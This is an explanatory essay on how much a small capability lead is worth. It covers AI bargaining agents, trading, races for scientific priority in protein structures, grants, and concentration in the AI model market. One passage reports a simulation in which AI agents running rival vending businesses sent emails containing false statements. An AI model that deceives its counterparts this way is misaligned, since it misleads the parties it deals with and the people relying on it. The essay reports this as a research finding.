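OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it completed fewer deals than average, which kept it from earning the most. The choice of seller model affected prices more than the choice of buyer model. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer, apparently because GPT-3.5 gave away most of what it could to any buyer.

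Zhu and colleagues also compared six versions of one model family, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions generally did better both as buyers and as sellers. The largest had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, so this comparison also covers a wide gap rather than a small edge.

### A larger pie, or a larger slice?

A more capable negotiator may help both sides by finding a better deal, or may take more from the other side. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, separated these effects in 9,840 simulated negotiations between a supplier and a buyer. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. They had to agree on both a quantity and a payment, so a poor contract could reduce the total profit available to share.

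Greater capability mostly increased the two sides' joint profit. Before subtracting the cost of delay, the strongest models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest of the nine models. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none. Avoiding such contracts is a substantial benefit, but a firm gets most of it by moving from a weak model to a middling one.

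How the two sides divided the profit often depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. When the same model played both sides, buyers received an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Capability helped within one company's range. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a buyer using GPT-5.2 got 37.9% and one using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27%.

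An even larger influence was how costly the agents believed delay to be. A classic model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows how sensitive bargaining can be to this. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, and each round of waiting reduces what it is worth to them. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractions of its value that the two players keep after each round, the first to propose gets

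(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% for the first player and 2% for the second. The first player then gets 0.02 / 0.0298, or 67%. This difference of one percentage point gives her about twice as much as her opponent, because the split depends on the ratio of the two rates.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the instructions told both agents how patient each side was. Among the factors the experiment varied, these patience settings explained 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the profit. The exact percentage depends on the range of settings the researchers chose. Still, a company can change an instruction for free, while a better model usually costs more.

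Instructions had much less effect in Anthropic's market. People who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell more often, get significantly better prices relative to what they had asked for, or pay less. A likely reason is that the other experiment told both agents what delay costs each side, which changes which offers are worth accepting, whereas telling one agent to sound tough may change only its style.

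### When general capability is not the right advantage

Language models also compete with software built for a single kind of negotiation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which shippers and carriers negotiated freight prices. Nine language models with up to 72 billion parameters lost significantly to the two best specialised programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of the larger models matched with a partner in only 2.5% of negotiations, because on the researchers' computer it usually took longer than the 90-second limit to answer. It might have done much better on faster hardware.

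Carriers in this market also had to compete for shippers. After bargaining with every carrier, each shipper worked with the one that offered the lowest price, unless that carrier had already found a shipper that paid more. One specialised carrier program found a partner 62% of the time in a balanced market but only 16% of the time when shippers were scarce. It had learned to bargain without competitors, so its bargaining skill helped little when shippers could easily choose another carrier.

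*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that more capable models were more likely to exploit weaker ones through deception. In its simulation, AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The researchers classified 12.6% of the agents' 2,583 emails to one another as misaligned, mostly because they contained false statements of fact. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if it was short of stock or had recently received one from the competitor it was writing to.

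This makes one way capability could raise profits less plausible, but it does not show that capability is worthless in business. The test counted messages, not the money they earned, and its results did not always distinguish lies from mistakes. A stronger agent can also earn more by honest means, such as ordering the right products.

### Why bargaining rewards capability when trading does not

In a large stock market, a weak trader is partly protected by the market price. She pays about the same for a share as the most skilled trader does, and that price already reflects most of what other people know. If her choices are no better than random, she gets an average result minus her costs. A weak bargaining agent has no such protection. The owner of the folding bicycle got $38 because her agent agreed to that price, even though the same buyer would pay $65.

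An agent also faces different rivals in the two activities. A bargaining agent needs to be better than its counterpart, while a trading agent has to know something that the market price does not yet include, which means being ahead of the best-informed people and machines trading the same stock. Two models can therefore differ greatly in capability and both earn nothing, because both are behind the market. This also makes the failures so far weak evidence about a future model that gets ahead of the market. Profits might stay near zero through many improvements and then rise quickly, until other traders obtain a similar model or the model's own trades become too large.

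Luck also makes a trading edge harder to see. Wang could not find an advantage in more than 9,000 decisions, because a share's random movement over a week is far larger than any likely gain from choosing it well. Anthropic found a clear difference with just 44 items, each sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Each item was the same in both markets, so the main difference was the bargaining.

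The contrast should shrink where a bargainer can easily compare prices. If fifty similar bicycles are for sale in the same town, even a weak agent can look up the other prices, and a buyer who gets a bad offer can walk away. Capability should help most with unusual goods, private contracts and services without a list price. It should also help only while the other side has a weaker agent, so neither side has an edge when both use the same model, as in Anthropic's all-Opus markets.

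## What does being slightly ahead earn a scientist?

Unlike traders and bargaining agents, who compete for money, scientists compete largely for credit, which later helps them win jobs, grants and prizes. By convention, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Taken literally, this *priority rule* makes research a winner-take-all race, in which a laboratory that publishes a week before an equally good rival gets all the recognition and the rival gets nothing for what may be years of work.

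*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) describes one reason for the rule. Once a result is public, a second team cannot prove that it would have reached it without the first paper, so other scientists can't easily divide the credit between the two teams. The problem dates back at least to Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who disputed which of them had invented calculus. Stein notes in a lecture that the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases of "multiple discovery" by 1961.

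### Finding the losers of scientific races

Races are hard to study because the losers often abandon their projects and leave no record. Hill and Stein found an exception in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The question of a protein's shape usually has one right answer, so two teams studying the same protein reach nearly the same result. Journals require authors to upload the shape to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps each upload secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the data after a year, so even unpublished projects leave a record.

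Hill and Stein counted a race when two or more teams had uploaded data on the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see a competitor's result. The winner was the team whose data became public first. They excluded races in which the releases were less than two weeks apart. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one case, researchers at Leiden University collected their experimental data on an enzyme complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team caught up and uploaded its result one week before Leiden, and the archive released Irvine's result two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

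Comparing winners with losers shows the value of finishing first only if the winners were not better scientists to begin with. The winners did have slightly stronger backgrounds. About 28% came from a top-50 university, compared with 22% of the losers, and their backgrounds predicted about 6% more citations. But the two groups' results were almost equal in technical quality, and adjusting for the teams' backgrounds hardly changed the estimated effects of finishing first. Both teams had also finished most of the work by this stage, so the order depended partly on how quickly editors and reviewers replied.

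### A 56–44 split

The table shows how the winning projects did and how much worse the losing ones did.

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Published in a journal | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Published in one of ten leading journals | 32% | 6.2 percentage points lower |
| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 21% fewer |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | 3.6 percentage points lower |

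The winning paper therefore gets about 56% of the two papers' combined citations and the losing paper about 44%, so finishing first helps, but the reward is far from winner-take-all.

Most of the gap arises because losing papers end up in less prominent journals. When both teams published in a ranked journal, the losing paper received about 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after adjusting for the journal. Editors of leading journals want new results. When a losing paper did appear in a journal such as *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90% of the time it was because the journal had received it before the competitor's result came out.

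The length of the lead matters too. Losing papers whose data came out within a month of the winner's received as many citations as the winner, while those about eight months behind received roughly half as many. If all the credit went to whoever was first, a one-day lead would be worth as much as an eight-month lead, just as any lead is enough when two trading firms race for the same stale price. Teams with weaker papers may also take longer to publish them, which could explain some of this pattern.

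Teams that learned of a competitor's result before uploading their own had more time to respond, and they typically took 1.4 years longer than teams that found out later. Many added further proteins or studied what the protein does, and some used the winner's published shape to help work out their own. Their papers received 28% fewer citations than the winners'. The full penalty for losing at this stage is probably larger, because the data leave out teams that gave up.

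Credit may divide differently in other fields. Two economists studying the same question often use different methods and data, so the second paper still adds something. In pure mathematics, a second proof of the same theorem may add less than a second experiment does in biology. The races also took place before AI systems such as AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins. Stein and Hill have since written a working paper on how AlphaFold has affected science.

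### What happens to the losers' careers?

Losing a race also had some effect on scientists' later work. Over the next five years, the losers were 2% less likely than the winners to publish anything else in the life sciences, and 6% less likely to publish another protein structure. Their later papers received about 20% fewer citations in total. The citation gap was 34% for scientists with up to seven years of publishing experience and 16% for those with more.

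A fifth fewer citations is a surprisingly large effect for one lost race, and some of it probably comes from people who left research. Scientists who published nothing seem to count as having no citations, and Hill and Stein's formula gives such cases a lot of weight. Among the less experienced scientists, who were 12% less likely to publish again, departures could account for most of the difference. Hill and Stein found no significant change in the number of papers the losers wrote.

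### Scientists expect to lose much more

In a survey by Hill and Stein, 822 structural biologists imagined that they had just finished a promising project and estimated how likely a competitor was to publish first, and what would happen to their own paper if the competitor's appeared in *Science*. The last column of the table covers only the races most similar to this scenario, in which the losing team learned of its defeat early and at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

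| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a competitor publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9% of the invited scientists responded, and those who worry about competitors may have been more likely to respond. Some may also have been thinking of competing papers that only partly overlap with their own, which the archive data would miss. But the differences are large, and these beliefs affect how scientists work. A researcher has to decide how much to hurry before she knows whether anyone else is working on the same protein, so she acts on the penalty she fears rather than the actual one.

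### Why competition can make the work worse

Spending longer on a project can improve it, but raises the risk that someone else will publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predict that the most important questions get the most hurried answers because they attract the most competitors. They tested this on projects to determine the shapes of proteins. They estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting its citations from facts researchers knew before they began, and measured quality by how much detail the experiment revealed and how well the proposed shape fitted the data.

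Proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Researchers also finished them more than two months faster, and the results were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that had less reason to hurry. These groups were tasked with filling gaps in the archive and published only about a fifth of their results in journals. Their work was also of lower quality for important proteins, but by much less. If both kinds of researchers faced the same difficulties, competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations.

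A survey experiment with 309 structural biologists supports this explanation. Those told that a competitor was probably working on the same project said they would finish it in 11 months, while those told they were probably alone said 17 months. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on that measure. Respondents were only saying what they would do, and they may be less careful in practice.

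Other teams later make up for most of the lost quality, but improving a protein structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. As with the fastest traders, part of what competitors spend to get ahead is wasted from society's point of view, although other researchers gain some value from having discoveries sooner.

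Journals can reduce the pressure by giving more credit to the runner-up. *PLoS Biology*, for example, considers papers that confirm or extend a recently published result. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated competition between scientists and found that rewarding priority led researchers to use smaller samples, which made their results less reliable. Larger rewards for second papers weakened this effect.

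### Patents: when does a lead make the rival give up?

Patents come closer to winner-take-all. If two inventors independently develop the same thing, patent offices generally grant the patent to whoever applies first, who can then usually stop the other from selling it. Inventors have often developed significant technologies almost simultaneously, according to a review in the online legal journal Jotwell. Some legal scholars worry that inventors therefore rush to the patent office instead of refining their inventions.

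In economists' models of patent races, the value of a small lead varies widely. Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth $10 million. Each needs exactly ten months to do the work, and one starts a month before the other. The early firm is certain to win, so its one-month lead is worth the whole prize. A rival that can see this should give up immediately, because everything it spends will be wasted.

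Now suppose that success requires a breakthrough, which takes each firm ten months on average. The chance of a breakthrough next month does not depend on how long the firm has worked, so economists call this a *memoryless* race. The firm that starts a month early has about a 10% chance of finishing before its rival begins. If it doesn't, the two firms then have equal chances. Overall, the firm that starts early wins about 55% of the time, so its rival has good reason to keep going.

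If the two firms start together but work at different speeds, each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, as in the contest success function with r = 1. A slightly faster firm therefore wins only slightly more than half of such races.

A project with several stages lies between these extremes. Suppose the patent requires two breakthroughs, each of which takes a firm ten months on average, and one firm has already made its first. The follower can win only by making two breakthroughs before the leader makes one more. Each breakthrough is equally likely to come from either firm, so the follower's chance is ½ × ½ = 25%, which is worth $2.5 million. If it stays in, the race will last another seven and a half months on average, so it should continue only if its research costs less than about $333,000 a month. Near that threshold, a small change in costs can decide whether the leader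 is certain to win or has a 25% chance of losing.

A lead can discourage a rival only if the rival knows about it. Structural biologists keep their work secret, so Hill and Stein modelled their competition as similar to a memoryless race. No team can see that it is behind, so all of them keep racing.

There is little evidence on what firms gain from winning a patent race. Thompson and Kuhn (2020) identified races by looking for patent applications that examiners had rejected for lack of novelty. Hill and Stein report that, in this study, winners innovated more afterwards and their later work was more likely to be related to the original patent. Winning could explain this, because a firm with an exclusive right to an invention has good reason to build on it. But winners might also have innovated more because they were more capable from the start, so the result shows the value of winning only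 to the extent that the firms were evenly matched.

### Just above and just below the funding line

Grant competitions offer another way to compare people of nearly equal ability. Reviewers score the applications, and the funder funds them from the highest score down until the money runs out. The last applicant funded and the first one rejected may have almost the same score, so which of them gets the money is largely luck.

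Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared grant applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. Those above it later accumulated more than twice as much research funding as those below, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a paper on how to award grants. Winners had more resources to spend on further applications, and some of those who missed out stopped competing.

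The gap could arise even if reviewers did not favour earlier winners. If people just below the line applied half as often as those above it, with the same success rate, they would receive half as much money.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) also studied scientists who narrowly missed a grant. Those who stayed in research did no worse in the long run than the narrow winners, and by some measures did better. This does not contradict the finding of Bol and colleagues, who measured funding and included people who had stopped applying. Wang and colleagues compared the later research of people who had carried on.

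Selection alone can make scientists who miss a grant and stay in research look better than those who win one. Suppose 100 scientists narrowly win a grant and 100 narrowly miss one. In each group, half would write ten important papers without a grant and half would write four, an average of seven. The grant adds half a paper per scientist, so the winners average 7.5. Of those who missed out, 20 of the less productive scientists leave research. The remaining 80 average (50 × 10 + 30 × 4) / 80 = 7.75 papers, more than the winners, although missing the grant did not help any of them. In total, the 100 who missed out write 620 papers, while the winners write 750.

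A researcher can check for this by also leaving out the 20 least productive winners. In the example, the remaining winners average 8.25 papers and are ahead again. If those who missed out still did better after this correction, the departure of weaker scientists could not fully explain the result. Hill and Stein suggest that grit may play a part. A setback could also lead a scientist to choose a better project.

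### The Matthew effect

Scientists who already have recognition tend to receive more of it, which Merton called the *Matthew effect* after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* explains that researchers choose what to read partly by the author's reputation, so two papers of equal merit can receive unequal recognition. Recognition then helps the better-known scientist do more work, which brings more recognition. *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect*, a study of prizewinners, compares this cumulative advantage to compound interest.

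Hill and Stein used the protein races to study how reputation affects the credit for almost identical results. They predicted how many citations each team would receive from its record and university, then used the predictions to divide the teams into better-known and lesser-known halves.

| Winner | Loser | Winner's share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Better-known | Lesser-known | 65% |
| Equally well known | Equally well known | 55% |
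| Lesser-known | Better-known | 46% |

Lesser-known teams that finished first still received fewer citations than the better-known teams they beat. Judging by the figures, finishing first adds about five percentage points to a team's share of the citations, and being better known adds about ten. Both groups produced structures of similar measured quality, though the better-known teams may have written clearer papers or drawn more interesting conclusions.

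If an early advantage grows like compound interest, the gap should widen with time. The funding study fits this prediction, since applicants who had been almost equal ended up with very different amounts of money. The evidence from scooped scientists is less clear. Being scooped had a smaller estimated effect on their careers after ten years than after five, but the ten-year estimates rest on fewer races and are too uncertain to show whether the gap really closed.

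The top 1% of researchers receive about 10% of the project grants from the US National Institutes of Health, according to *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods*. This concentration alone is not evidence of cumulative advantage, because large differences in ability could also produce it, as in Shockley's account of why a few scientists publish so much.

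### Being first is not the same as being better

Studies of races and funding cutoffs compare scientists of nearly equal ability so that differences in ability don't distort the results. They therefore measure the benefit of being first or ranking just above the cutoff, but not how much a scientist gains from being more able.

Suppose a laboratory becomes fast enough to win 60% of its races instead of 50%. With the 56–44 split, its expected share of the citations in those races rises from 50% to

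0.6 × 56% + 0.4 × 44% = 51.2%.

Only about 5% of projects in the archive were in such a race, so the extra wins would hardly change the laboratory's overall record. Greater speed could still be valuable because the laboratory could complete more projects, especially if each result sped up the next, as it might for AI systems that do research. A more able team may also choose better questions or solve proteins that no one else could. Comparing two teams that solved the same protein within months of each other cannot measure any of these benefits.

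## Does a slightly better AI model take the market for AI models?

The runner-up in the protein races still received about 44% of the citations. A company that sells access to the second-best AI model might do much worse. Several developers offer models that do the same jobs, and many customers can use one as easily as another, so they have little obvious reason to choose the weaker one.

### Why the best model might take everything

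In the 1980s the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton studied markets in which all buyers agree on which product is better and differ only in how much they will pay for quality. They showed that if better quality costs little more to supply, only a few firms can survive, however many buyers there are.

Suppose model A scores slightly higher than model B on a scale that every customer cares about, and running either model costs almost nothing. The table shows the prices the two developers would settle on and what each would earn.

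| Monthly value of one point to a customer | A's lead | Price of A | Price of B | A's share of customers | Revenue per 100 customers, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $1.50 | 2 points | $2.00 | $0 | 100% | $200 and $0 |
| $1 to $3 | 2 points | $3.33 | $0.67 | 83% | $278 and $11 |
| $1 to $3 | 1 point | $1.67 | $0.33 | 83% | $139 and $6 |

When customers value quality almost equally, A takes the whole market, like the better singer in the theory of superstars. When they differ more, B keeps the customers who value quality least, but A earns 25 times as much as B. Halving A's lead halves its revenue and leaves its market share unchanged, so in this theory a tiny lead wins most of the customers but little revenue.

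Training costs could turn that large share into a monopoly. B may earn too little to train its next model, and if it gives up, A can charge for the full value of its model rather than the small difference between the two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe this concern in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* before arguing against it. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two, such as a railway line. The market for AI models could be one because training is expensive (OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4), while answering one more question costs very little. Conversations with users could widen the gap if they help the most popular developer improve its model. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want governments to consider regulating prices or financing competitors. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have also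 examined whether the industry will become concentrated.

### Why it might not

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They compare about $1 billion for training a model such as GPT-5 and $5 billion for running it with the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025. But this counts only one training run, and a developer must keep paying for new ones to stay ahead.

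Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive when they argue that catching up with the leader costs little. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion model for about $350 million a year later, or $125 million after two years. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model well ahead of GPT-4 for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about six months behind the best closed ones. They also expect user data to matter less now that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning on tasks their own engineers have built.

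Developers that fall behind tend to catch up where they are weakest. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's rating in categories such as coding and creative writing with its best rival's. For every ten points a developer trailed in a category, its next model gained an extra 4.8 points there. The pattern was clear for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test.

Buyers may also disagree about which model is better. Fradkin (2025) points out in *Demand for LLMs* that no developer can expect to have the most capable model all the time. A developer without it can still charge more than its costs if some customers prefer its models for other reasons, such as their style or how well they work with a particular coding tool.

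### How long do leaders stay in front?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to examine these questions. Three of the four authors, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 that reports the same main patterns.

The top-scoring AI models now hold their lead for less time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led the Intelligence Index, a combined test score from the company Artificial Analysis, for roughly a year. From about April 2024, models from several developers replaced one another at the top much more often, usually by small margins.

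Usage changed even faster. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic, up from about 30% in September. In February, none of them had been released yet.

Much of this turnover was between models from the same company. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost hardly any traffic. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, seemed to attract new usage on its release rather than take it from rivals. A better model can therefore succeed without winning many customers from other developers.

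The leading developer did change, though. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic peaked at about 50% in early 2025, Google's rose to just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI also led for a time after it released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, notes that xAI gave away access for a period, so its lead is weak evidence of quality. OpenRouter mainly serves people who build software, and its data leave out direct users of apps such as ChatGPT, who may switch less readily.

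### One winner for each kind of work

A single company often dominates one kind of work on OpenRouter without dominating the whole platform. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage market share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Translation scored close to 8,000, as it would if two companies split the traffic 89% to 11%. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The platform as a whole scored much lower because different companies led in different kinds of work.

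These figures fit a version of Shaked and Sutton's theory in which each kind of work is its own market, but they do not show that the best model wins each market. Translation was the most concentrated category, yet its customers chose models with an average score of 0.32 on the Intelligence Index, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Programmers chose more capable models, with an average score of 0.51. Across all kinds of work, models scoring about 0.6 or less handled 90% of the tokens.

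This is consistent with Raman and colleagues' finding that models within 150 rating points of the leader receive 70% of the traffic. The leader would win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points below it, so many of the popular models were noticeably weaker than the best one.

Customers settle for weaker models partly because better ones cost more, whereas the theory assumes that extra quality is cheap to supply. Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point on the 100-point Intelligence Index went with a price about 4% higher. The index explained only about a tenth of the variation in prices, so other differences between models matter too.

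### Cheap models that most buyers pass over

The largest of those other differences is whether a model is open. At the same measured intelligence, open models cost about 87% less than closed ones, with estimates from 85% to 91% depending on which other factors the calculation included. If buyers cared only about test scores and price, open models should have taken most of the market.

Open models handled about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. The introduction to the 2025 paper says that their share stayed below 30% throughout, but the paper's weekly figures contradict this. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third in late 2025. Open models' share of spending was smaller. If they handle a quarter of all tokens and charge 87% less for each, they collect about 4% of what customers spend.

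The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that OpenRouter's customers kept choosing closed models even when an open one was cheaper and did better on tests, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025). Some buyers may distrust open models, worry about privacy or want better customer support. The tests may also miss abilities that matter in practice.

Fradkin gives a similar example involving two closed models. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input and scored 60.4% on a coding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet customers used Claude more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both models, because Gemini had been available for only a few weeks, at first with strict limits on use, and Claude took the test without its extended reasoning. Still, Claude remained popular with programmers. Aubakirova and colleagues found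 that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period they studied, while Google received about 15%.

If tests miss part of what customers pay for, they can hide a large advantage as easily as exaggerate a small one. A developer that trails by a point on an index may be well ahead at the work its customers do.

### What do customers prefer?

Caoui tried to measure those preferences directly, using LM Arena's blind votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much users value each feature of an answer. He then calculated how much better off the models released between July 2024 and July 2025 had made the average user.

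The gain was between 38% and 54%, depending on whether people choose the best model for every question or stay with one company. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain overall and 71% in coding. Most of the rest came from style, such as tone, readability and formatting. For practical advice, style accounted for almost half of the gain.

In an earlier survey, the average American user valued AI models at $98 a month. Based partly on that figure, the improvement was worth about $37 to $53 a month per user. This is the benefit to users, not income for developers, who offered many of these models free. People voting on a single answer also don't see the price or how the model performs over a long piece of work. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its estimates may change.

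For some users, style even outweighs intelligence. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because enough of them preferred its style.

### Easy to switch, but many stay

Fewer customers on OpenRouter switch over price than one might expect, given how easy it is to change models. Many companies host the same open model and so sell nearly identical products, but Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that raises its price by 10% loses only about 10% of its traffic for that model. OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the host, partly by price, so customers who choose for themselves may respond even less to price.

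On Azure, slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three quarters two years earlier. Most of the firms that used several still sent more than 90% of their traffic to one. OpenAI's models were almost the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so this concentration is little evidence of whether firms would move to another developer's models.

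Aubakirova and colleagues tracked how many customers returned to a model in later months. Most groups of customers left quickly, but about 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among those who started later. The researchers suggest that customers stay with the first model to solve their problem because they build their software around it. If so, even a brief lead would be valuable.

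At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. People who try a model in its first weeks may be heavier users with more serious work, who would have stayed longer with any good model. Later users also had newer alternatives to move to. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar customers who happened to start at different times.

Old versions also keep some users. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that customers of a Chinese routing service still used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, after newer Qwen models had come out. Firms that have already tested a model and adjusted their instructions to it may see little reason to repeat the work for a slightly better one.

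### Why growing revenue does not reveal the value of a lead

AI revenue has risen very quickly as models have improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, links every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index to about ten times as much revenue. Taken at face value, that relationship implies 17% more revenue for one point and about 13% more for the 0.77-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

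But that relation describes growth over time, when all the leading models improve together and customers find more uses for them. Suppose the best score rises from 150 to 165 while the industry's revenue grows from $10 billion to $100 billion. Two companies with identical models might each grow from $5 billion to $50 billion, or one company might stay a single point ahead throughout and collect all the industry's revenue. Both cases fit the tenfold relation, so we can't use it to work out how much a one-point lead over a rival is worth.

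Recent revenues do not follow the scores closely either. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, above $65 billion at the end of July. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's above $40 billion in mid-August. On these figures, Anthropic's revenue was about 60% higher, although the two companies' models had been almost level on Epoch's index in June. In late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reported that OpenAI had almost reached $70 billion. A rise of three quarters in under seven weeks is so large that the reports may not be counting the same thing. Even if the figures are accurate, the companies differ in prices, products and kinds of customer, any of which could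 affect revenue more than a point on an index.

### Does a small lead pay for itself?

Suppose a developer spends an extra $1 billion on training to take the lead and holds it for four months. To break even in that time, it has to earn an additional $250 million a month after running costs. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, that is almost 5% of monthly revenue. If a one-point lead on the Intelligence Index let the developer charge 4% more without losing customers, it would fall slightly short of breaking even. If the lead also won customers who stayed after it ended, the spending could easily pay off.

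This decision depends partly on how much customers will pay for still better models, which is uncertain. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) includes a parameter for how quickly gains in quality stop raising the price buyers will pay. Programmers may keep paying for improvements long after people who need translations have stopped.

High prices for the best models can also disappear quickly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, takes this as evidence that much of OpenAI's price had been profit rather than cost. Du also finds that prices of cheap models halve every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models show no clear trend. The lack of a trend for flagships is partly due to the method, which counts a model as a flagship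 only if it costs more than $5. A model whose price falls to $5 or less drops out of the group instead of lowering its average.

Developers have mostly used improvements to keep their prices from falling, not to raise them. Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, so a developer that kept selling a GPT-4-class model would have had to cut its price almost to nothing to match its competitors.

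Each point of lead on the Intelligence Index has therefore been associated with a price only about 4% higher, and leads have usually lasted for months. But developers that fell two years behind have lost nearly all their pricing power, so companies have a strong reason to keep spending even if no single lead pays for itself. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers still run large losses, and attribute them mainly to investment in research and growth. Usage data cannot be used to test this explanation, because they cover purchases and prices but not the cost of training and running the models.

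## Can a small lead in AI research widen by itself?

Leads among AI developers have usually lasted only months. They could last longer if a developer used its better model to build the next one sooner, since each lead would then help produce another. A large saving or a famous first result does not necessarily bring the next improvement closer, though it can look like the start of this process.

### A small saving on a very large base

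AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests pick out the best. Google has used it to look for savings in its own computing. The value of such a saving depends mostly on the size of the company. Freeing 1% of computing capacity is worth $500 million a year to a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing, and $500,000 to one that spends $50 million.

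A 1% saving in computing puts a developer only about three days ahead of a rival with the same number of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and a developer growing at that rate adds 1% about every three days.

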